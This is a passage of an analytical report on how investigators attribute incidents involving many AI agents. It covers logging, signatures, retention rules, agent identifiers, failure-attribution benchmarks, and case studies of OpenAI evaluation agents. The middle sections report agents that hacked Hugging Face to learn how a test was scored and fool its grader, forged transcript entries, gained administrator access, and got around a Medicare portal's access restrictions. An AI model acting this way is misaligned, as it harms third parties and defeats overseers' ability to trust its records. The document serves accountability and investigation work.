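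Investigators can order some events without relying on clocks. A message must be sent before it is received, so matching a sending record to its receipt fixes the order of those two events, whatever their timestamps. A shared service can also number requests as they arrive. This gives the order of arrival, but not the order in which the agents made their decisions. For example, the wholesaler's search may have reached the service after the release even though its agent had not yet seen the new list. Investigators can check this from the last version number the agent received.

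### What a signature proves

An investigator who relies on the logs of the firms under investigation will want a way to detect later edits, such as a digital signature on each log entry. The signer uses a private key to compute a code from the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact entry and that nobody has altered it since.

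A signature on an entry stops the retailer from changing its account after handing the entry over. It does not show that the entry is true, since the retailer could validly sign a false statement that its agent released no slots that morning. It also does not show that the time in the entry is right, or that the person using the key was its rightful owner, since keys can leak and organisations share them.

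To expose omissions, each log entry can instead include a fingerprint of the one before it (a short code that changes whenever the content does), so that removing an entry from the middle leaves a visible break. The firm could still hide the break by recalculating every later fingerprint, unless it had regularly given its latest fingerprint to an outside party. Neither measure can reveal an event the firm never logged.

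Receipts help with both false and missing entries. If the freight service signs a receipt for each release and the retailer's agent signs each request, each side will hold a document that contradicts a false denial by the other. Two firms can agree on the same false story, but the freight firms' interests differ, because the wholesaler and the manufacturer would both benefit from proof that the retailer's releases triggered their agents' actions.

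### What logging costs, and how to reduce it

The prompts and tool results in complete traces may include private information such as names, addresses and browsing histories. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports contain only redacted logs, while developers and deployers keep the complete logs, with anonymised user and session identifiers, in case an investigator asks for them. Sidhu and colleagues are more cautious about replacing names with pseudonyms, citing research on attacks that undo it.

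Trade secrets raise a similar problem with fewer technical remedies. System prompts and scaffolding code are commercially valuable, and the freight logs would show each firm how much its competitors ship. For serious enough incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators secure access, for example on the developer's premises. However, few outsiders can then check the findings, and regulators with access may lack the expertise to analyse what they see. Legal uncertainty also deters companies from documenting incidents thoroughly, since they may not know what liability the records would create.

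Pooling logs from several firms makes analysis easier, but one leak then exposes every firm. Firms can instead pool a basic record of each request, with only the sender, receiver, time, reference, version number and a fingerprint of the content, while the content stays with the firm that produced it. If an investigator later asks for the content, the fingerprint shows whether the firm has altered it. Short, predictable messages need a random value mixed in before fingerprinting, or anyone could recover a message such as "release slot 31" by trying every slot number. The pooled records still reveal who does business with whom and how often, so they remain sensitive.

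These basic records need little storage. At its full capacity of 1,000 requests a minute, the freight service handles 1.44 million requests a day. At 300 bytes per request, the records take up about 430 megabytes a day, or 80 gigabytes in six months. Full traces can need much more, because they can include every web page and tool result that an agent reads, along with long stretches of reasoning.

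Keeping only a sample of records saves space, but it works badly when the evidence is spread across organisations. If three firms each keep one run in ten, chosen independently, the chance that all three keep the runs involved in a given incident is 1/1,000. If they base the choice on a common reference, so that they all keep or all discard the same chain of runs, the chance rises only to 1/10. Keeping everything for a few weeks and thinning it afterwards seems much better, provided somebody notices the incident before then.

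How long developers keep the rest can depend on risk. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. They recommend longer periods from the start for agents that handle money, use people's accounts or view weapons-related content. They found that, as of May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default.

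These rules have a gap for incidents like the freight outage. Each firm would judge the risk of its own agent, and an agent that books lorry space looks harmless, so all three would keep their logs for only the minimum period, even though the danger came from the agents in combination. Extending retention whenever an automatic monitor raises an alarm would help only partly. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Access on request would also help only partly, because the request has to reach the right firm before the default retention period ends.

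### What the law requires and what proposals would add

The main logging duties in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, concern high-risk systems. These are systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and certain systems connected to the regulated products in Annex I. Article 12, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use.

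Article 19 of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. *Article 26* (European Commission) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

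None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because the technical standards were late. High-risk systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

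The same regulation lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order operators under its supervision to keep data needed to assess compliance, and an operator that ignores the order can be fined. Such an order cannot preserve logs that were deleted before it arrived.

Six months is longer than a 30-day default, but these duties would probably not have helped in the freight case. Booking lorry space does not look like a high-risk use. Even if it were, the duties fall on the providers and deployers of the agents, while the request-by-request log belongs to a freight service that is neither. Article 12 also states what logs are for but does not require a common identifier or reference, so three firms could each comply fully and still produce logs that nobody can match up.

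Technical proposals are more demanding. Ezell and colleagues want every component's complete inputs and outputs recorded by default, labelled with times, locations and identifiers for the session, model and component. Reid and colleagues also recommend logged inferences and a signed shared log, and *Auditable Agents* proposes recoverable chains. These proposals complement one another reasonably well, but all depend on organisations choosing to implement them. Experiments with incomplete traces show that missing fields make faults measurably harder to locate.

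### What developers disclose

It is hard to tell from outside how much of this developers already do. The best survey is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documented 30 widely used general-purpose agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers relied on public material and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents' behaviour. They tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent. Of the 1,350 fields in total, 227 were empty, and the gaps were worst for safety, at 135 of 240. Developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries. An empty field means the researchers found no public information, so the developer may still keep excellent records internally.

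Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and six more showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. For many of the agents that businesses use to automate work, public information did not reveal whether anyone could monitor individual runs. Twelve agents either gave users no way to monitor their usage or only notified them when they reached a limit. The records a company stores also differ from what a user sees on screen, and an investigator who arrives two months later needs the stored records.

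When businesses build agents on another company's platform, the records are split between companies from the start. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, where business customers configure agents on HubSpot's platform and the agents run on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and customers have no way to inspect how the model behaves. An investigator reconstructing one run would need the customer's configuration, HubSpot's orchestration records and possibly OpenAI's model logs.

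Developers also disclosed little about how other parties can recognise an agent. Twenty-one of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven published stable technical identifiers and network addresses that a website could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. A freight service that received a request from one of those six might log it as coming from a human customer.

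Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests, which lets the receiving site verify them against a published key. Staufer and colleagues argue that without such signing it is much harder to verify an agent's identity or prove what it did. They are clearly right that signing helps verify identity, up to a point. The signature confirms that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but the site would probably still have to ask OpenAI which user's run sent it.

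## Finding out which agents took part

An investigator can only request logs for agents that somebody knows about. Within one company, the systems that start and stop agents can provide a list of them, but nobody keeps such a list across companies, and open environments have no authority that could keep one. Agents also often share credentials, so even the freight service can't count the agents behind its three customers' access keys.

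Operators could fill many of these gaps, but they have little reason to volunteer the information. The manufacturer would add forty suspects by admitting that it had forty agents on the freight service that morning, and nobody could easily contradict it if it admitted to only one.

### Where the Moltbook figures come from

Even when a platform registers every agent, its records may not show who is on it. At the end of January 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that a configuration mistake let anyone on the internet read and change the database of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. Wiz's post *Hacking Moltbook* reports that one table held 1.5 million registered agents and their access tokens, and another held more than 17,000 human owners, or about one for every 88 agents.

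Each row in the owners table is an account, and one person can open several accounts. Many of the accounts may also have been hard to trace. CTech's *Wiz finds major flaw in Moltbook*, an early press report, mentions the email addresses of more than 6,000 owners, while Wiz gives a total of 35,000 addresses. The two figures are probably compatible, because 29,631 of Wiz's addresses came from a separate list of people who had signed up for a future product. If so, roughly two-thirds of the owners had no email address on file, and an investigator might have had only a social media name to identify them.

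The figure of 1.5 million is even less informative. Anyone could register agents in a loop with no rate limit, and a person could post as an "agent" by sending an ordinary web request. Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network was largely humans operating fleets of bots (quoted in Fortune, 2026). People who openly registered 88 scripts each would have produced the same gap between the numbers of agents and owners as the fabricated identities that Reid and colleagues suspect.

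The exposed tokens also let outsiders act as any agent on the platform. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* calls the result ambiguous identity. Wiz confirmed the problem by editing a live post. Until Moltbook fixed the database, a harmful post under an agent's name was weak evidence that the agent had written it.

### What an investigator can go on

Without a reliable register, the investigator has to compile a list of agents from the traces they left in other people's systems. The best evidence is usually a verifiable identifier, such as a signature made with a private key. The signature ties a request to the key almost beyond doubt, so an impostor has to steal the key or persuade its holder to lend it. But one key may serve many agents, as with the key used to sign all ChatGPT Agent requests.

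Account and payment records are often the quickest way to identify a principal, because a bank or sales department has usually checked who the customer is. But they show who opened or paid for an account, who may not be the person using it. An agency may pay for a dozen clients' accounts, and a fraudster can use a stolen card or a shell company. Stolen logins cause worse errors because they point to real, innocent people. In the Hugging Face incident described below, agents used access tokens whose owners had accidentally left them exposed on the internet, so anyone who checked only the account records would have suspected those owners.

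Network logs record the address each request came from, which identifies the hosting company or internet provider. But many unrelated agents can share a cloud provider's addresses, and anyone can route traffic through someone else's machine. In the same incident, some of the traffic passed through a computing environment that an unconnected customer had rented from the cloud company Modal. The addresses still help investigators decide whom to ask next, and requests that arrive together from the same unusual place may be related, even if their source is still unknown.

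The investigator can also ask model providers to search their logs for something distinctive, such as a rare web address or a stolen password. If the search term is rare enough, a match is better evidence than a payment record because it can identify a particular run. But that run did not necessarily use the term first, since agents copy text from one another. A negative answer is weaker evidence than a match because the provider may have deleted the logs or searched carelessly, and outsiders can rarely check. If the agent ran an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on a private machine, there may be no provider with logs to search.

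Inference from style and behaviour comes last. It works well for telling models apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on texts from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It named the right source for 97.1 per cent of new texts, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Much of this accuracy remained when another model rewrote or translated the texts. If the suspect agent still answers questions, an investigator can also test it directly. In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2025) distinguished 42 model versions with over 95 per cent accuracy, using as few as eight questions.

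These figures apply to a fixed list of candidate models, and a real suspect may be running something that is not on the list. Rare models cause a further problem. Suppose that 1,000 agents used a service, that ten of them ran on model X, and that the classifier is right 97 per cent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the four other models. It will correctly flag about 9.7 of the ten. It will also misclassify about 30 of the other 990, and a quarter of those errors, about 7.4, will land on X. The chance that a flagged agent really runs on X is then

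9.7 / (9.7 + 7.4) ≈ 57 per cent

Several texts from the same agent would improve the odds of identifying its model, unless its operator had told it to imitate another one. Even a perfect result identifies only the model, which may have thousands of instances with different principals. Behavioural clues, such as when an agent is active, which tools it often uses or a mistake it repeats, can narrow the search further. But agents with the same instructions will have the same habits, and anyone who knows which habits an investigator is looking for can copy them.

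### Giving agents identifiers

Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if agents carried identifiers from the start. Alan Chan and various co-authors have developed this idea in three papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. It suggests that companies supplying computing power or online tools could help collect this information for agents that people run themselves, since those agents usually still rely on such companies.

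*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, which would distinguish forty agents of the same design. Other parties could use the identifier to look up information such as the system's incident history. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds identity binding, which ties an agent or its actions to the legal identity of a person or company. It treats certifying an agent's properties as a separate function. Identity binding is most directly relevant to principal attribution, while instance identifiers are relevant to causal attribution.

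Existing web standards can partly identify agents. In Web Bot Auth, which an Internet Engineering Task Force working group has been developing, an agent's operator publishes a public key at a fixed address on its own web domain. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and names the domain. The website then fetches the public key and checks the signature, which shows that the domain's operator vouches for the request. The signature doesn't show which instance sent the request or for whom. It also doesn't show whether the operator is reputable, because anyone can register a domain and publish a key. Another standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, lets an access token name both a user and the software acting for that user. This would help when one agent serves many people, if the token's issuer had checked both names.

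Agent identifiers can compromise privacy. If an agent shows the same identifier everywhere, the sites it visits can combine their records and learn what its principal reads, buys and worries about. An issuer can prevent this by giving each session a new identifier and revealing the principal only when a court or regulator asks. However, the issuer can still link every session to the principal, and once it deletes those links, investigators can no longer use the identifiers to find the principal.

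A second objection is that the people whose agents cause the most trouble will not adopt identifiers. Chan and his co-authors reply that parties who deal with agents can create demand for identifiers, for instance by refusing service to agents without one. That should work for the freight service, which has contracts with all its customers and could require an identifier for every instance. The reply is less convincing for a public website, because some agents present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. A site that cannot tell such an agent from a person would have to demand identification from everyone.

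Identifiers may also be false. Anyone who found Moltbook's open database could read all of its agents' tokens and the codes for claiming ownership of the agents. Issuers can cancel a stolen key and make registration expensive enough to discourage people from inventing thousands of agents. Neither measure helps if an agent uses somebody else's login, as happened at Hugging Face. In that case, an identifier helps only if the operator's infrastructure attaches it to all outgoing traffic, where the agent cannot remove it. Identifiers therefore seem most useful for ordinary accidents, in which nobody tried to hide and the only problem is that nobody kept track of which agents took part.

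### How OpenAI found its own agents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack and that the software around the model looked like a tool for security research. They did not know which model the system used, or even whether it was commercial or open-weight. With good interaction data from the victim's side, they could establish what kind of attacker this was but not its identity.

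The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running them in an internal evaluation based on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability maintained outside the company. OpenAI describes how it found this out in its technical report of August 2026. On 17 July, after hearing about the intrusion, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led its staff to unexpected behaviour in an ExploitGym run. They had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face.

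The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion, and that it had also found the same account and the hostname of an OpenAI server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI (2026) said so publicly on 21 July.

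The two companies had no common identifier in their records, so they matched them through a few shared strings. This happened only because OpenAI's staff were trying to help with some leaked passwords. Neither company could have made the match alone, because Hugging Face did not know which operator to ask and OpenAI did not know that the intrusion it had read about involved the credentials in its files.

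After an alert on 27 June, OpenAI staff correctly traced related suspicious traffic inside the company's research network to an ExploitGym evaluation, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. It was another three weeks before anyone connected the agents with harm to another company. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Names and labels also misled people. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts a correction that Hugging Face made on 30 July. ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's use of it. The agents had also passed through an outside system labelled CyberGym, the name of another test, but an unknown third party had set up that system and it differed from the original. An investigator who trusted the label would have contacted the wrong people.

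### Counting some 1,200 agents

Once OpenAI knew that the agents were its own, much better records became available. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

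To find the participants, OpenAI searched the test-run transcripts for the board's location in its package store, the internal server from which agents install software. The search matched 1,074 runs of an internal research model and 122 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The researchers combined these with an earlier, partly overlapping selection, for a total of about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

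A search of this kind can miss agents that communicated some other way, so METR checked it by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this sample, METR estimated that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. With 100 messages, a share near 95 per cent has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. Many transcripts had gaps, so METR had records of a bit over 90 per cent of the activity.

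METR attributes the attack almost entirely to the two models, with about 95 per cent of the agents running on the research model and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. It could not rule out a small contribution from other models. Analysing style would not have got much further than this split, and would still have left hundreds of agents on the same model to tell apart. The transcripts distinguished these agents, but only OpenAI had access to those records.

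The transcripts also changed the account of what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face believed that they had come to steal the test's solutions, according to a passage from its later reconstruction quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Many had already decided that their tasks were impossible and hoped to fool the scoring program.

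Even with this access, the records had weaknesses that would matter in a dispute over a particular agent:

- *Names*: The agents chose their own. Two with the same task both called themselves PHASEONE with a different ending, and until their third visit the researchers took the word for a stage of a project.
- *Times*: The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but none for individual actions. METR reconstructed these and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
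- *Forged entries*: Some agents learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. All were obvious small tests, but a careful forgery would be harder to notice.
- *Late copying*: OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. Agents had gained administrator access to the systems behind it by the day before, so METR could not exclude that they had altered or deleted messages.
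- *Unreliable help*: The transcripts were too long for three people to read, and the researchers delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These made errors that went unnoticed for some time.

The finding that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face is well supported, because it rests on matching records from both companies. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are less certain, because they are estimates from one company's data. METR did not set out to check OpenAI's own report, and it had to request data from OpenAI's systems rather than retrieve it directly. The participants were unusually easy to find because one operator ran them all and had kept records of their reasoning. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to fifty companies, someone would have had to persuade each company to run the same search.

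### When only the operator notices

Unlike Hugging Face, the Australian government did not notice when an OpenAI agent breached one of its systems. On 18 June, the agent was researching Australian spending on medicine when it got around the access restrictions on a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed the breach.

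| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| Harmed party detects it independently | By 16 July | No |
| OpenAI connects it with its own agents | 20 July | 11 August |
| OpenAI informs the harmed party | 20 July | 10 September |
| Days from first access to notice | 9 | 84 |

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only because it was looking for other misbehaviour. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the company had started a broad review of its models' activity after the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had not noticed that attack in July, the June breach might still be unknown.

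OpenAI took 54 of the 84 days to find the breach, a delay that better monitoring could have shortened. It took the other 30 to tell anyone outside the company, although by then it knew whose agent and whose portal were involved. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* adds that the notice went to a public mailbox normally used for reports of security flaws. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, the agency that runs the portal then reported the matter on 15 September to the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cybersecurity authority.

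Investigators then had to find out where else OpenAI's agents had been. Albanese named three other public bodies whose websites the agents might have used. His deputy, Richard Marles, later said that those visits appeared entirely normal and involved only public information. To check this, an investigator needs the websites' June logs as well as OpenAI's account. A website that keeps logs for 30 days would have deleted those logs more than three weeks before OpenAI found the breach and nearly two months before OpenAI told the government.

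## Locating the agent at fault when records exist

How much an investigation loses when a log is deleted depends on how much the complete log would have revealed. Researchers have measured this with teams of AI agents that fail at set tasks, such as finding a fact on the web or repairing software. Even though one organisation runs all the agents and keeps all the records, and somebody usually knows the right answer, the leading methods blame the wrong step about half the time or more.

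### Reading the log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 logs in which a team of agents failed at a task. Of these logs, 126 come from systems that a program assembled, with a different system for each log, built for a single question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system that people designed by hand.

For each log, three experts named the agent mainly responsible and the step of its decisive error, which the paper defines as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Each expert was unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels, and the three discussed these until they all agreed. The work took about 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log. The experts did not test their labels by correcting the mistakes and rerunning the agents, so the labels are careful opinions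 about what would have happened.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to a language model, GPT-4o, in three ways. In the first, the model read the whole log at once and named an agent and a step. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first that it judged to be a mistake. In the third, it decided which half of the log contained the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on until one step remained. This binary search needs only seven decisions for a log of 128 steps, but after one wrong decision it can no longer find the mistake.

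| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Search by halves | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

These figures are averages over the two groups of logs, with and without the correct answer to the task. The paper's headline results, 53.5 per cent for finding the agent and 14.2 per cent for finding the step, come from different methods, so no single method achieved both. Reading the whole log was the best way to find the agent, but it found the step less often than guessing did.

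Accuracy also fell as the logs grew longer. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy at identifying the step at fault. They did better in aggregate, and each correctly identified which agent was most often at fault across all the Magentic-One logs. That is useful to a company deciding which agent to improve first, but much less useful to someone who has to explain a single outage.

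### What the inputs add

The Who&When logs record each agent's output but not its input. Suppose an agent reports that a parcel weighs 40 kilograms when it weighs 4. A developer cannot tell from its output whether the agent misread the correct figure or copied a wrong one from another agent. Chen and colleagues analysed all 184 cases and found that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of them, or about 39, from outputs alone. These cases are still labelled, so an attribution method can be marked wrong for disagreeing with a label that was partly a guess.

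The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs from three systems: 85 from Captain-Agent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single coding agent, but the benchmark treats its planning, coordinating and tool-using parts as separate components. A program between the agents and the language model recorded every request and response. Each run also comes with a copy of the system that researchers can run again, and with metadata such as the agents' roles, instructions and tools.

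Three experts labelled these runs too, this time with the inputs available. Before they discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, using a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts therefore disagreed about the step 36 per cent as much as they would have by labelling at random. They later reached a consensus on every case, but when only one expert reads a trace, another might well have picked a different step.

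Chen and colleagues then tested how much accuracy depends on the records. In their agentic method, a language model searches the trace. It can list all the outputs, open the input and output of any step, and submit an answer at any point.

| Records available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

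The paper reports the improvement from the bottom row to the top as 22 per cent for the agent and 76 per cent for the step. These are relative gains, from 54 to 66 per cent for the agent and from 17 to 30 per cent for the step. Out of 100 failures, complete records would help the method name the right agent in 12 more and the right step in 13 more. The relative gain for the step is so large mainly because it starts from only 17 per cent. Losing the inputs and metadata from complete records would reduce correct identifications of the agent by 18 per cent and of the step by 43 per cent.

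This is the cleanest available measurement of how much missing fields hurt attribution, because the failures and the method are the same in every row. It probably understates the effect after a real incident, since even the bottom row includes every agent's outputs in the right order, whereas a real investigator may have nothing from some agents. The main tests used GPT-4o, and a newer model might get more out of the same records.

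Complete traces helped least with early mistakes. When the decisive step fell in the last third of a Magentic-One run, the method found it 52 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when it fell in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or a false assumption may show no effect until it makes a visible step fail much later. So when an automated reader finds no mistake early in a log, that is only weak evidence that none occurred there.

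### Tracing how an error spread

Later methods try to get from the visible failure back to its origin. The method of Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, has five stages, most of which a language model carries out:

1. Find the step at which the failure becomes visible, usually a wrong final answer.
2. Turn the log into a dependency graph, in which arrows run from each step that produced a piece of information to the steps that used it.
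3. Follow the arrows back from the visible failure, then forward again, noting where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected. Separately, look for loops in which the agents repeat themselves without progress.
4. Choose up to four suspect steps, two from the paths and two from the loops.
5. Decide which suspect's correction would have saved the run.

The last stage resembles a but-for test, but the model only predicts the corrected run without executing it. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also relies on hypothetical corrections, but its rule for the graph is stricter, with an arrow between two steps only if the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. Applied strictly to the freight outage, this rule would leave no arrow leading to the failure, because no single firm's 400 requests a minute were enough to stop the service.

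The next table sets the results of Liao and colleagues beside the earlier ones.

| Method | Failures | Correct answer given | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | Who&When, Magentic-One | No | 33% | 9% |
| Dependency graph (Liao and colleagues) | Who&When, Magentic-One | No | 74% | 33% |
| One step at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | Who&When, generated systems | No | 26% | 15% |
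| Dependency graph (Liao and colleagues) | Who&When, generated systems | No | 67% | 50% |
| Agentic search (Chen and colleagues) | TraceElephant | Yes | 66% | 30% |
| Agentic search (Chen and colleagues) | TraceElephant | No | 59% | 26% |
| Agentic search, then re-running (Chen and colleagues) | TraceElephant | Yes | 67% | 33% |

Only rows with the same failures and the same information are comparable. Those rows show that scores on Who&When have improved since 2025, with GPT-4o as the underlying model for both the earlier and later results. Liao and colleagues compared the graph method with ten other approaches, and its step scores were the highest. But its lead of 3.45 percentage points over the next best on the Magentic-One logs is a difference of two logs out of 58. It also did worse with three other models in place of GPT-4o, finding the step in 25 to 29 per cent of the Magentic-One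 logs.

Many other results come from benchmarks with the same names but do not belong in the table. Wang and colleagues give their method the correct answer. *RecordRoute* (2026) trains on each benchmark's own labels, so part of its score may come from learning how those particular experts label. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses TraceElephant but discards the inputs, which are the main reason to use it.

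A method can score well without using the log's content. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares published results with rules that ignore that content. On the generated systems in Who&When, always naming the first step is right 15.9 per cent of the time. Published methods range from 12.5 to 51.6 per cent, so the better ones clearly beat the rule, but some do not.

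Researchers who insert an error into a run themselves know where it is, so they don't need expert opinion to locate it. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failures made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. However, the insertion can leave marks that would not exist in a real incident. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such marks in Who&When Pro. In runs labelled ALFAgent, the recorded reasoning ended at the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7 per cent of the time.

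### Re-running from a suspected step

An investigator can test whether a suspected action caused the failure by re-running the incident. The investigator restores the files, databases and messages to their state just before that action, changes only the action, and lets the same agents continue. If the failure no longer happens, the action looks like a cause.

TraceElephant's version is less thorough. It takes up to three suspected steps, changes the instructions the agent received at each, and checks only the next three steps instead of waiting for the outcome. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues chose the short window because many failures stem from the design of the whole system, so even a good correction may not make a long run succeed.

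A single successful re-run proves little, because the agents might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) criticises earlier work for not separating repairs from chance successes. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how common chance successes are, using agents that handle refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online shop. They went back to a random step in each of 62 failed runs and repeated the agent's original action. The agents then succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time.

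A fair test therefore needs a control in which the agents restart from the same point with the original action. Canale and Soulis run the corrected and original versions five times each and subtract the original's success rate from the corrected version's. In one of their cases, an agent failed to send a customer a required email about compensation. Two of the models they tested proposed corrections that each succeeded four times out of five, against once out of five for the control. If the corrections had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about one time in ten, so five re-runs of each version are too few to judge a single incident. Five are reasonable for comparing models across 62 failures, though even there none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant.

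A common rule of thumb gives the number needed for each version:

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference in success rates that the investigator wants to detect, and *p* is the average of the two rates. The rule gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. To test one suspected step, the investigator needs about 44 re-runs of each version if a correction raises the success rate from 30 to 60 per cent, but about 364 if it raises the rate only to 40 per cent.

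Searching a whole run takes far more work than testing one suspicion. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs and measured its chance of success from each point, looking for the step where that chance fell most. This took an average of 331 re-runs per failure, including about 55 used only to test other methods' answers. When they simulated repeats of the whole procedure, the procedure found the exact step with the largest fall only 28 per cent of the time.

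In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. Shen and colleagues could more reliably identify a point of no return, the earliest step from which they were 95 per cent confident that the chance of success stayed below 15 per cent. They found one in every run, typically six steps after the largest fall. Either the largest fall or the point of no return could reasonably be called "the decisive step", so investigators who use different definitions will often contradict each other.

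The same experiment raises doubts about labels made by reading alone. Four language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, marked the first mistake in each failed run. Only 7 of their 188 answers matched the step where the chance of success fell most. At about two-thirds of the marked steps that Shen and colleagues tested, the chance of success did not fall. The same was true of 5 of the 10 tested steps that a human expert had marked. The runs involved a single agent, and the instructions were to mark the first mistake instead of the decisive one, so the result does not directly discredit the labels in Who&When, but nobody has checked those labels this way.

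Some runs cannot be repeated. Shen and colleagues tried to recreate 94 runs and failed with 24 because commands printed different values the second time. They discarded those 24, but an investigator with only one incident cannot do that. A replay can also work but differ slightly from the original, which is a less obvious problem. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that averaging more re-runs reduces random noise but generally cannot remove a systematic difference. If investigators replayed the freight outage on a copy of the service with no other customers, the absence of those customers would bias every re-run in the same direction, however many they ran.

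### Assumptions that break in a shared environment

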